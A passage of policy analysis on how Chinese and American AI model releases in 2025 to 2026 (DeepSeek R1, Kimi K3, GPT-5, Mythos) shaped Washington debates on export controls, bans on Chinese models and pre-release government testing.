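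Some companies also benefit from the claim that AI is hype. Nvidia benefits when officials think AGI is distant, because selling chips to China then seems less dangerous. Hammond says Nvidia's views on chip rules are "obviously prejudiced by their revenue strategy". Companies that oppose safety rules benefit because a legislator who considers AGI a fantasy has less reason to require testing for it.

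The most convenient position for an investor in AI combines the two framings by treating AI as too ordinary to need special safety rules but too important to slow down. Andreessen Horowitz told Wiener that his bill's benefits to California were "essentially nil", and its cofounder Marc Andreessen has called Chinese dominance the greatest single risk of AI. The position is consistent if AI is mainly a source of economic and military strength that people can easily control. OpenAI's version is harder to defend. Lehane wrote that American companies were approaching AGI, and in the same document asked for relief from state rules on the security of frontier models in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government.

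Publishers also have a stake, because the case for paying writers is stronger if models only copy what they have read. Three media executives or lobbyists testified at the Senate hearing on journalism. Critics without such a stake can also be wrong. Leach appears to have no commercial interest in AI, but she writes that models only reproduce patterns in existing work, a view that is hard to hold after the mathematical proofs of 2026.

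### Telling belief from convenience

A motive for making a claim is a reason to check it, but doesn't make it false. Nvidia would profit if officials believed that export controls were useless, and that might still be true. If an executive offers evidence that anyone can examine, such as a count of Chinese chip production, his salary is irrelevant once somebody has examined the evidence. His interests matter much more when he asks officials to take his word.

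An example with invented numbers shows how much a speaker's interests matter. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that China is only months behind. A company that wants subsidies might say so with a probability of 0.9 if it is true and 0.8 if it is false. After hearing the company, the official should raise the estimate only to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%. Now suppose that saying so would cost the company money, so it would speak up with a probability of 0.3 if the claim is true and 0.05 if it is false. The estimate should then rise to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.05), or about 86%. Statements that hurt the speaker deserve more weight. Jensen Huang's admission in December that smugglers were moving Nvidia's chips was one such statement, although he made it under pressure from senators.

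Siegel points to emails between Altman and Musk from around OpenAI's founding, before there was money to be made, in which both seemed genuinely afraid of what advanced AI could do, particularly in Google's hands. So Altman may have been sincere about AGI even if he exaggerated China's program to intelligence officials two years later.

Investments are harder to interpret. Soon after publishing his essay, Aschenbrenner started a fund that now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, mostly in energy, chips and data centers. He gains if officials believe him but loses money if AI disappoints, so the fund is evidence that he has a financial interest in his argument and also believes it.

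The strongest evidence of what legislators think of China would be a position that hurts their own voters. Barr represents Kentucky, a coal state, so his use of the race to promote coal is weak evidence of his views on China. It would be much stronger evidence if he cited the race in support of a policy that would close Kentucky mines.

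## How Chinese model releases change the debate

A major Chinese model release helps show what people in Washington believe, because they all react to the same event within days and many have already stated their views publicly. DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, drew especially strong reactions. Each time, a Chinese company announced high scores and a low price, technology shares fell, commentators looked for a historical comparison, and officials made statements and then proposals. Many of the proposals predated the model their supporters cited, and few have taken effect.

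### DeepSeek R1 and the Sputnik comparison

R1 is an open-weight "reasoning" model, which works through a problem in steps before it answers. On January 28, 2025, David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, called it roughly as capable as OpenAI's o1, a model about four months older. He estimated the American lead at three to six months, according to Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*.

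The model's low reported cost caused at least as much alarm as its ability. DeepSeek said it had trained the model for less than $6 million. *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek* (Meyer, 2025) notes that this figure left out earlier research and experiments. Robert Trager of Oxford University thought investors were selling because they believed a fast follower could capture much of the gain without paying to be at the frontier.

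DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT that weekend as the top free iPhone app in the United States, The Independent reported. On Monday, January 27, Nvidia's shares fell 17%. According to The Edge Singapore, the company lost $589 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss in U.S. stock market history.

The investor Marc Andreessen had already called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". The Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, shocked the United States in 1957 and helped start the space race, so the comparison implies that the country should spend more and move faster. It fits R1 poorly because the Soviet Union reached orbit before the United States, whereas R1 roughly matched a model OpenAI had released months earlier.

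Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, took up the phrase on the day of the crash. Schumer (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, told the Senate that DeepSeek's announcement was "precisely why I made AI a top priority" in the previous Congress. In a longer speech, *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Need To Expand Bipartisan Efforts*, he said that R1 was nothing compared with what would happen if China reached AGI first. He was describing a race to AGI, but R1, a cheap chatbot that matched an older American one, was weak evidence for it.

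Other senators drew more ordinary lessons, which Bloomberg Government's *China’s DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025) collected that week:

- Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, questioned whether DeepSeek was as powerful as it claimed, but wanted to keep the most advanced American models out of Chinese hands.
- John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, passed on a suggestion that China might be lying. If the technology was real, he thought it was good news, because American companies could build on it.
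- Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, thought the country was on the right track and wanted incentives to build more at home.
- Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, blamed President Biden's AI policies for holding the United States back.

Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry and also welcomed the prospect of cheaper AI. When a reporter asked him in February whether DeepSeek was a national security threat, he said no and called it "a very good development" (Internet Governance Project, 2025).

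### Two releases with smaller reactions

Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K2 Thinking on November 6, 2025. The model scored 44.9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 questions on many subjects, compared with 41.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5. Thomas Wolf, a cofounder of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, asked whether this was "another DeepSeek moment", according to The Star's *Why new model of China’s Moonshot AI stirs ‘DeepSeek moment’ debate*. The Commerce Department's testing center, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release but still behind the leading American ones.

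DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026. According to *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* (Gordon, 2026), the model was cheap and could run on Huawei's chips, but it shocked markets less than DeepSeek's earlier model had.

| Release | What drew attention | Price or cost | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | Roughly equal to OpenAI's o1 | Reported training cost under $6 million | Nvidia fell 17% in a day |
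| Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | Ahead of GPT-5 on some tests | Six to ten times cheaper to use than American rivals | Developers debated whether it was a second "DeepSeek moment" |
| DeepSeek V4, April 2026 | Near the frontier on DeepSeek's own choice of tests | $3.48 per million output tokens, later $0.87 | Milder than in January 2025 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | First in a blind test of front-end coding | $15 per million output tokens | Nvidia fell 1.2%, TSMC 7% and SoftBank 9% |

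Nvidia's stock market loss after K3 was a small fraction of its loss after R1, even though K3 seemed closer to the best American models when it was released. The comparison is rough, because the K3 figure comes from the middle of a trading day when chip shares were already falling. But by 2026 investors had seen several good, cheap Chinese models, so another one surprised them less.

Politicians, by contrast, made much more serious threats after K3 than after R1. By then American companies were building products on Chinese models. The maker of Cursor, a coding tool, had acknowledged in March that its Composer 2 agent ran on a version of Kimi, and the delivery company DoorDash was using Kimi for some of its simpler work.

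### Eight months behind, or two

The length of the American lead depends heavily on which tests are used. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro, the main version of V4, was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) ran its own tests, some of them private so that developers could not train on the answers, and found that the model was about eight months behind and performed about as well as GPT-5.

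CAISI borrowed its method from school testing. It treated each model as a student with an ability *θ* and each task as an exam question with a difficulty *δ*, and assumed that the chance of success was

*p* = 1/(1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*)).

It then put the abilities on a scale where 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro 800. On a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

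The results behind that average vary widely by subject. On one set of competition mathematics problems, V4 Pro got 97% and GPT-5.5 got 100%. When CAISI asked the models to rewrite software in another programming language, V4 Pro got 44% and GPT-5.5 got 78%. A senator can cite the mathematics scores to raise alarm about China or the software scores to argue for selling it chips.

In May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Washington and Beijing could set up a protocol on AI safety only because the United States was ahead. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) cited the eight-month estimate of that lead alongside his remark. Eight months is a long lead for someone selling software, but it would be uncomfortably short for Aschenbrenner, who wanted a lead of perhaps two years.

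### Kimi K3

Moonshot released K3 on a Thursday and promised to publish the weights on July 27. In tests by Arena, where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them, K3 ranked first in front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see), ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It ranked third on a broader index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to TNW's *Trump’s AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows “how you lose the AI race”*. Fable 5 cost $50 per million output tokens, more than three times K3's price.

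On Friday, shares in the chipmaker TSMC fell 7% despite a 77% rise in quarterly operating profit, and Apple briefly passed Nvidia as the world's most valuable company. Gordon reported that many observers, including Dario Amodei, had not expected a Chinese lab to come so close for another six months. Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead*, while Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks.

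Later tests by the American and British governments found K3 well behind leading American models at exploiting software flaws. Britain's AI Security Institute had earlier estimated that open models trailed the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten in early 2025, and The Decoder judged that the K3 results fit this pattern. The gap had therefore narrowed by two or three months in about a year and a half, which is a real gain for China but a much slower one than the first headlines suggested.

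### One model, several lessons

R1 divided people over export controls. DeepSeek had trained it on Nvidia's H800, a chip that Nvidia weakened to comply with American limits. Critics concluded that the controls had failed, while supporters concluded that they leaked and needed tightening. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) found the same split between the two governments. The House China committee described the chip as a chokepoint with leaks, while Xinhua, China's state news agency, described a blockade that DeepSeek had broken.

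In January 2025, it was too early to tell whether the chip export controls worked. Sam Bresnick of CSET estimated that they had so far cut China's training capacity by only 10% to 15%, and thought they might need another year or two to have their full effect. Moonshot's K3 came out within that period, so it should have been a better test. But Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, suggested that Moonshot had evaded the limits on Nvidia chips, and the Commerce Department is investigating. If he is right, K3 is evidence of weak enforcement, and it is still unclear whether well-enforced controls work.

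LongCat 2.0 is harder for supporters of the controls to explain. Meituan, a Chinese food delivery company, released it in June 2026 and said it had trained the model entirely on Chinese-made chips. Paul Triolo told Gordon that this would have been "inconceivable" when the controls began.

Sacks argued that both releases showed American companies needed fewer rules. After R1, he said Trump had been right to revoke Biden's order on AI safety because it had held American companies back while China imposed nothing similar. Meyer pointed out that China had recently adopted extensive safety rules of its own. K3 appeared 18 months after Trump revoked the order, so it could no longer explain China's progress. Sacks now blamed bans on new data centers, state laws and a push for federal approval of new models. Blocking data centers could plausibly slow American laboratories, but Anthropic's approval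 scheme, put forward five weeks earlier, was only a proposal and can't have helped Moonshot train K3.

Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, thought Congress should investigate the spending. He pointed to a Goldman Sachs chart showing American cloud companies spending about $1 trillion on capital projects in 2027, roughly eight times as much as their Chinese counterparts. Alvin Graylin, a technology specialist quoted in DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026), saw a "major US AI bubble" and expected a correction within three to twelve months. Anthropic's successful stock market debut in November is evidence against his prediction, but his deadline has not passed.

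The spending comparison is imperfect because data centers serve customers as well as train models, and because a follower can spend less partly by using discoveries the leader paid for. K3 also supports only one of the hype claims. It gives people a reason to doubt that American AI companies can keep charging high prices, but only because it is a good model, so it doesn't support the claim that AI can't do much.

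The investor Vinod Khosla blamed immigration policy for scaring away talent. Gavin Baker, a fund manager, thought K3 was bad for OpenAI and Anthropic but good for nearly everyone else in the industry, including chipmakers and software companies.

### Old positions and changed minds

Schumer is the clearest example of someone who used R1 to argue for a position he already held. He said he had made AI a priority in the previous Congress, and he asked for more of the same bipartisan work.

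Sacks's position was just as steady, but his tone changed within a week. In January 2026, half a year before K3, he was already warning that too much pessimism about AI could cost America the race (Bove, 2026, *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*). The day after K3's release, he called the model "concerning" and wrote, "This is how you lose the AI race." Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* noted that he was proposing the same remedy he had championed for years. By July 24, when others were citing K3 to argue for limits on open models, he wrote that "the Kimi Panic needs to stop".

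The two statements are compatible, since a race can be close without justifying a ban. But the proposed remedy changed that week from fewer rules to more, while K3's scores stayed the same. The events of 2025 also didn't change his estimate of the gap. He put it at three to six months that January and gave the same range several months later, when PC Gamer quoted him arguing again for less regulation.

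Trump is more likely to have changed his mind. He called DeepSeek a good development in 2025, but in July 2026 he threatened to block American access to Chinese models. K3 does not fully explain this shift. In April, Kratsios had accused foreign companies of exploiting American models (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*), and some of the advisers who opposed restrictions had left. Trump had also not carried out the threat by November, when he was warm toward Xi Jinping.

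Observers who expected China to need another six months had to revise their forecasts. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that K3 had overturned the conventional wisdom that China was six to eight months behind, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. He also told Chow, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on." A shorter gap changes estimates of China's position, but it need not change anyone's view of when AGI will arrive or whether Beijing is trying to build it first.

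### The return of old proposals

The Trump administration had considered restricting Chinese models well before K3. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes four ideas from 2025:

- The Commerce Department could add several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, a trade blacklist.
- The National Security Agency (NSA) and the White House cyber office could warn companies about Chinese AI laboratories.
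- An executive order could let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches.
- Commerce could use its powers over supply chains against Chinese open-weight models.

Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation blocked all four. Sriram Krishnan, whom Axios calls an important voice in the White House, later left. K3 and new worries about cybersecurity then revived the effort.

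The case for restrictions in July relied heavily on distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. White House officials said Moonshot had used it to copy Anthropic's most powerful model. Bessent threatened sanctions on July 21 while insisting that the administration supported open-source AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026).

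Companies use distillation widely, often on their own models, and not everyone considers it theft. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, found it "ironic" that companies claim a right to train on public data and then forbid others to learn from their models. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a think tank, told DW that talent and resources explained much of K3's success. To the extent that distillation explains it, American laboratories have more to protect, but a company that depends on copying will find it hard to take the lead.

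Industry quickly objected to the idea of blocking foreign models. A group of 179 start-ups told the administration that doing so would protect the largest companies and act as a "tax on intelligence". Jensen Huang of Nvidia said Americans should "absolutely" be able to use Chinese models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump administration under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026). Sacks accused the leading closed-model laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition. One person close to the administration told Axios that those laboratories or their allies suggested a ban every three to five months.

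Everyone in this dispute has money at stake. Start-ups save money by using Kimi, Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs it, and OpenAI and Anthropic would gain customers from a ban. But the start-ups' point about competition is sound, because few American open models could match the Chinese ones on price and performance.

China's commerce ministry responded on July 27 by accusing Washington of "AI hegemonism" and threatening countermeasures, according to The Express Tribune's *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism', threatens countermeasures over potential probes* (2026).

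### Measuring danger instead of the gap

Five weeks before K3's release, Daniel Remler argued in CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) that Washington should judge Chinese models by what they can do, rather than by how they compare with American ones. A model that can run a cyber campaign by itself is dangerous even if an American model is more capable. Remler also thinks that rankings make officials complacent when the American lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks.

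He assessed seven Chinese developers and sorted the risks into three domains. The kinetic domain covers military uses, hacking and possibly biological weapons. The cognitive domain covers censorship, surveillance, propaganda and espionage. The economic domain covers industrial dominance and foreign dependence on Chinese technology. In each, he separated harm the Chinese state causes deliberately from harm that follows when Chinese companies' models spread around the world.

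His recommendations mostly concern information. The Commerce Department would publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each advanced Chinese release, and the Energy Department would run classified tests. The government would also issue cybersecurity alerts, set testing practices for cloud companies, report on China's AI industry twice a year and hold monthly meetings with allies.

K3 soon showed how the two approaches differ. Government testers found that it performed poorly against American models at exploiting software flaws, which is reassuring if the concern is how models rank. But they also found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House China committee, quoted the second finding in a letter to the commerce secretary (Khanna, 2026). He also used K3 to complain that CAISI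 had lost two directors since April and had stopped publishing results on Chinese propaganda and censorship.

A test of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai), also supports Remler's distinction. The nonprofit SaferAI found that the model was only a few months behind leading American models on hacking and biology tasks but refused none of the dangerous requests, according to TNW's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

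Remler is right that the gap is a poor measure of danger, but it still matters for defense. If American companies have better models several months earlier, they can find and fix flaws before attackers with weaker tools discover them. The value of that head start depends on how fast people install the fixes.

In August, after K3's release, Remler went further in Just Security and called for standards as well as tests. Any model that passed would count as safe, whatever its origin, though he thought no Chinese model would come close to passing. Such a standard would be fairer than a ban based on nationality because it would treat all models equally. It would also cause problems for American developers of open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards from those models too.

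### The House chairmen's report

On November 20, 2026, two House Republicans, John Moolenaar of the China committee and Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the Homeland Security Committee, made the fullest official case against Chinese models. They had begun their inquiry with letters to companies in April, three months before K3, according to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026).

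In the report's foreword, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the China committee replace the Sputnik analogy with Huawei. They recall that Congress warned about the Chinese company's network equipment in 2012. Small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to remove it. The chairmen still want to build something better, as the Sputnik analogy suggests, but they also want to keep a product out before people depend on it.

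The comparison is partly convincing. A company can download a model, rename it and build it into other products, so tracing it is harder than finding a radio on a tower. But the chairmen estimate that replacing a model can take months of work, while removing network equipment took years. They also warn that Beijing may restrict foreign access to its best models. That would hurt companies that count on updates, although China can't take back weights they have already downloaded.

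On the race itself, the chairmen wrote that people can no longer assume Chinese models are "safely six months behind", particularly in cybersecurity. Their main example is a Zhipu model that, according to an American AI company, could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The gap had barely narrowed from six months, and the important change was that anyone could now download a model with this dangerous ability, which is Remler's point about absolute risk. The American company had an interest in the comparison, but the government's standards institute also judged Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model yet at cyber tasks.

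The report's 12 recommendations include an American open-weight program, a list of the AI components in a product, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, as Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. The chairmen also asked Trump to give American developers of open models access to federal computing power, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. More American open models would reduce dependence on China but not the risk from hackers, who can misuse American models just as easily.

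### Which proposals took effect

Two days before the chairmen's report, Reuters reported that the Treasury and the White House science office were discussing a milder measure, which would require companies that use Chinese models to say so on their websites. This would apply to companies such as Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen in customer service. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) also reported that officials had so far not restricted or punished Chinese AI companies.

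| Proposal | Outcome by late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Put more Chinese laboratories on the Entity List | Officials dropped it in 2025 and have only threatened it since; Zhipu was already on the list |
| Make American hosts of Chinese models liable for breaches | Officials dropped it in 2025 |
| Use supply-chain rules against Chinese open models | Officials dropped it in 2025 |
| Issue a government warning | Officials dropped it in 2025, but the NSA and two other agencies issued a joint advisory in September 2026 |
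| Impose sanctions for distillation | Bessent threatened them but had imposed none |
| Block Chinese models nationwide | Trump threatened it but had not done it |
| Promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones | Congress advanced a bill in September |
| Make companies disclose their use of Chinese models | The administration was still discussing it |
| Keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure | The House chairmen recommended it |

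The advisory, which the House investigators drew on, is the clearest example of a revived idea taking effect, though it is not binding. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) covered the September bill. The stricter measures that took effect in 2026 concerned rented chips, and the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive affected their timing more than K3 did.

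Government testing also became faster. CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek's models eight months after R1's release, but CAISI and its British counterpart published a preliminary assessment of K3 before the end of July. By August, CAISI had issued five reports on Chinese models, according to CNAS (2026).

The Entity List shows why stronger measures are difficult. Zhipu is on it but still publishes weights that Americans can download. A rule on federal contracts or on cloud companies would be easier to enforce, because the government can check what its suppliers run. The government might have to start with its own websites, since Reuters reported in September that one of them was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed federal regulations.

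## How American model releases and incidents change the debate

American companies' releases have moved opinion in Washington in both directions. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, encouraged officials who thought AGI was overhyped. Eight months later Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company declined to sell it to the public. The administration, which had mocked AI safety, was soon arranging to test models before their release.

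### GPT-5 and the "best case scenario"

OpenAI had led people to expect a much larger and more capable model each time the number in the name went up. But GPT-5 was a refinement that would earlier have been called something like GPT-4.5, according to Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences*. At launch, the software that chose which model would answer each question broke down, usage limits were tight, and many users disliked the new personality. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the company had "totally screwed up some things".

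Shortly afterward David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, said this might be the "best case scenario for AI". The leading models were clustering around similar scores, and he called predictions of mass job losses "as overhyped as AGI itself". This view fits the race for market share well.

Transformer reported within days that the popular story was now that AI was approaching its limits. It predicted that policymakers would adopt that story and feel less urgency about preparing for powerful AI. Transformer disagreed with Sacks, and nobody surveyed officials that month to check the prediction. If national security practitioners did lose interest in AGI, the effect had worn off by the spring and summer of 2026, when most of those in the IST survey expected AGI by 2032.

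GPT-5 also can't have caused the policy that Sacks used it to defend, because the administration had reversed its H20 ban and published its Action Plan in July, before the model's release. GPT-5 was a new argument for a course he had already chosen, much as DeepSeek's R1 had been for Chuck Schumer.

GPT-5 was on the exponential trend that earlier models had set on METR's graph of time horizons, so the measurements did not support the conclusion that progress had stalled. A steady trend can still feel like a slowdown if a company releases models more often. Suppose ability doubles three times between two numbered versions. If the company releases nothing in between, users see an eightfold jump. If it releases a model after each doubling, users see only a doubling each time, although the total gain is the same. OpenAI had released two strong reasoning models, o1 and o3, between GPT-4 and GPT-5,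 so people were already used to much of the improvement.

Sacks was right that the leading models were close together, but companies can stay level with one another while all of them improve quickly. He could have made a better case from other METR research published around the same time, which found that AI agents often wrote working code that people couldn't easily use because its testing, formatting or general quality was poor. That was a good reason to doubt how useful the models were in August 2025, but little reason to expect them to stop improving. The longest time horizons METR has measured have since passed a full day.

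### Mythos and the banks

On March 20, 2026, the White House published a framework for AI legislation that would largely leave American companies alone so they could outpace Chinese ones, according to GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?* Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7 and said the model could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser if a user told it to. Anthropic gave access to a small group of companies, including Amazon, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, so they could repair important systems before other developers had similar models.

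That same day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called bank executives to the Treasury to warn them. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) lists the heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs. JPMorgan's chief executive could not attend. Regulators classify all these banks as systemically important, meaning trouble at one could threaten the financial system. Officials arranged the meeting at short notice, though many of the executives were already in Washington for an industry meeting.

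Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on television. He said there was "definitely a sense of urgency" and that Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back until officials "have figured everything out".

The reaction is more informative because the administration was fighting Anthropic in court. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labeled it a "supply chain risk", a term normally applied to foreign adversaries. Officials therefore had a reason to dismiss the warning as publicity. One of them accused Anthropic of "fear tactics" in Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*, but conceded that the tactics were working. Another said the Energy Department wanted Anthropic's help because it worried about Chinese attacks on the electricity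 grid. Since officials wanted the model despite disliking the company, they probably believed it worked.

But few of them had tested Mythos. In April, news outlets disagreed about whether the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks, had access to the model. Axios listed the agency among those testing it, while GZERO Media reported that CISA had been unable to get access. Much of the government was responding to a company's claim that it could not yet check, like the players in RAND's exercises.

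In Congress, alarm about AI and fear of losing to China came up in the same conversations. At a House roundtable on April 16, Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether, in the AI race, "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, warned members that the country could lose its competitive edge if they neglected national security. Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, didn't think AI would kill everyone but wanted substantial federal funding for safety research. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), republished by Representative Dave Min's office, describes members of both parties worrying openly about Mythos.

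### Who should have the model

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went to the White House on April 17 to meet Susie Wiles, then the chief of staff. A source close to the negotiations had told Axios that it would be "a gift to China" for the government to deprive itself of Mythos. Afterward the White House called the talks "productive and constructive", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026).

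The two sides then disagreed about how many others should have it. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recounts that Anthropic wanted to expand access from roughly 50 companies to 120, and that the White House objected on security grounds. (Its author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.) Officials also feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve the extra companies and the government at once. Anthropic replied in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* that computing power was "not a constraint" and that it was working with the government on "America's lead in the AI race". The company used the language of the race to argue for wider access, as the source close to the negotiations had done to argue for government access.

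Both sides had a reasonable case. Each additional company can find and fix flaws in its own systems, but it also creates another chance for the model to leak, and some unauthorized users had reportedly gained access to Mythos already. If each company independently had a 1 in 200 chance of leaking the model, an invented figure, the chance of at least one leak would be about 22% with 50 companies and about 45% with 120. Whether the extra 70 companies are worth that added risk depends on which systems they run, so including a power company might be justified while including an advertising firm probably would not.

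### The turn to testing before release

On his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Biden's order on safety testing. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick removed "safety" from the name of the government's testing center, now CAISI, and promised that its standards would no longer limit innovators.

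On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before their release, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). The White House was also drafting an executive order at the time, which Trump was due to sign on May 21. He postponed the signing, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of the order. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Sacks and other technology leaders had called him before he postponed. Trump said the stricter version could have hurt American competitiveness.

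Trump signed a narrower order on June 2. It gave the government 30 days of access before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Sacks had by then left his White House post for an outside advisory council. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) cites a source who said Sacks still secured the shorter period and kept the scheme voluntary when others wanted it to be compulsory.

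The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets up a classified process for measuring how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The Treasury must also form a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. The order does not mention AGI, biological weapons or loss of control.

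The order rules out reading "this section" as authority for compulsory licensing, but the government has other powers. On June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic responded by switching off both models for all customers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented for the government to apply export controls to AI models and access to them.

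Lutnick's letter cited the danger that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might exploit the models, according to a Reuters report relayed by Kim (2026) in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it believed officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. The company considered the problem minor and argued that the same standard would halt new releases across the industry, but repeated that the government should have the power to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. By the end of June, Commerce had allowed Anthropic to release the models to specific trusted partners.

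OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 two weeks after the order to Anthropic. At the government's request, it limited access to a small group of partners it had identified to officials. Altman called the restriction "bad news" for users. The administration approved a broad launch in early July.

| Measure | Date in 2026 | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | May 5 | The companies agreed to them |
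| Executive order on frontier models and cybersecurity | June 2 | Agencies must carry it out; developers can decline to take part |
| Export-control letter to Anthropic | June 12 | Binding on Anthropic; Commerce later relaxed it for trusted partners |
| Limited launch of GPT-5.6 | June 26 to early July | OpenAI complied with a request |
| Framework for evaluating frontier models | Early August | Voluntary and, as of mid-October, unpublished |

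The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to compulsory approval. The think tank leans Democratic and distrusts Trump, but OpenAI's behavior in June supports the argument. A company that has just watched a rival lose its best products for defying or misjudging the government will think carefully before refusing a request. The argument is harder to support for later releases, because outsiders can't see which models officials have reviewed or what they asked for.

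The White House planned to keep the finished framework secret from everyone except participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reported that in June the White House had told CAISI to pause publication of its model reviews while agencies carried out the order, although CAISI published an assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) objected that people outside the process would not learn the criteria or the reasons for any decision. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered. He also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two pieces represent one critic's view.

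*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the framework exempts lower-cost open models. The exemption suits an administration that wants American open models to compete with Chinese ones, but it means the framework does not cover the models whose safeguards users can most easily remove.

### Why one release calmed officials and the other alarmed them

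GPT-5 was an ordinary improvement, but it looked like a failure, largely because its name had led people to expect a leap. Mythos had no version number to raise such expectations, and people first heard of it as a model too dangerous to sell.

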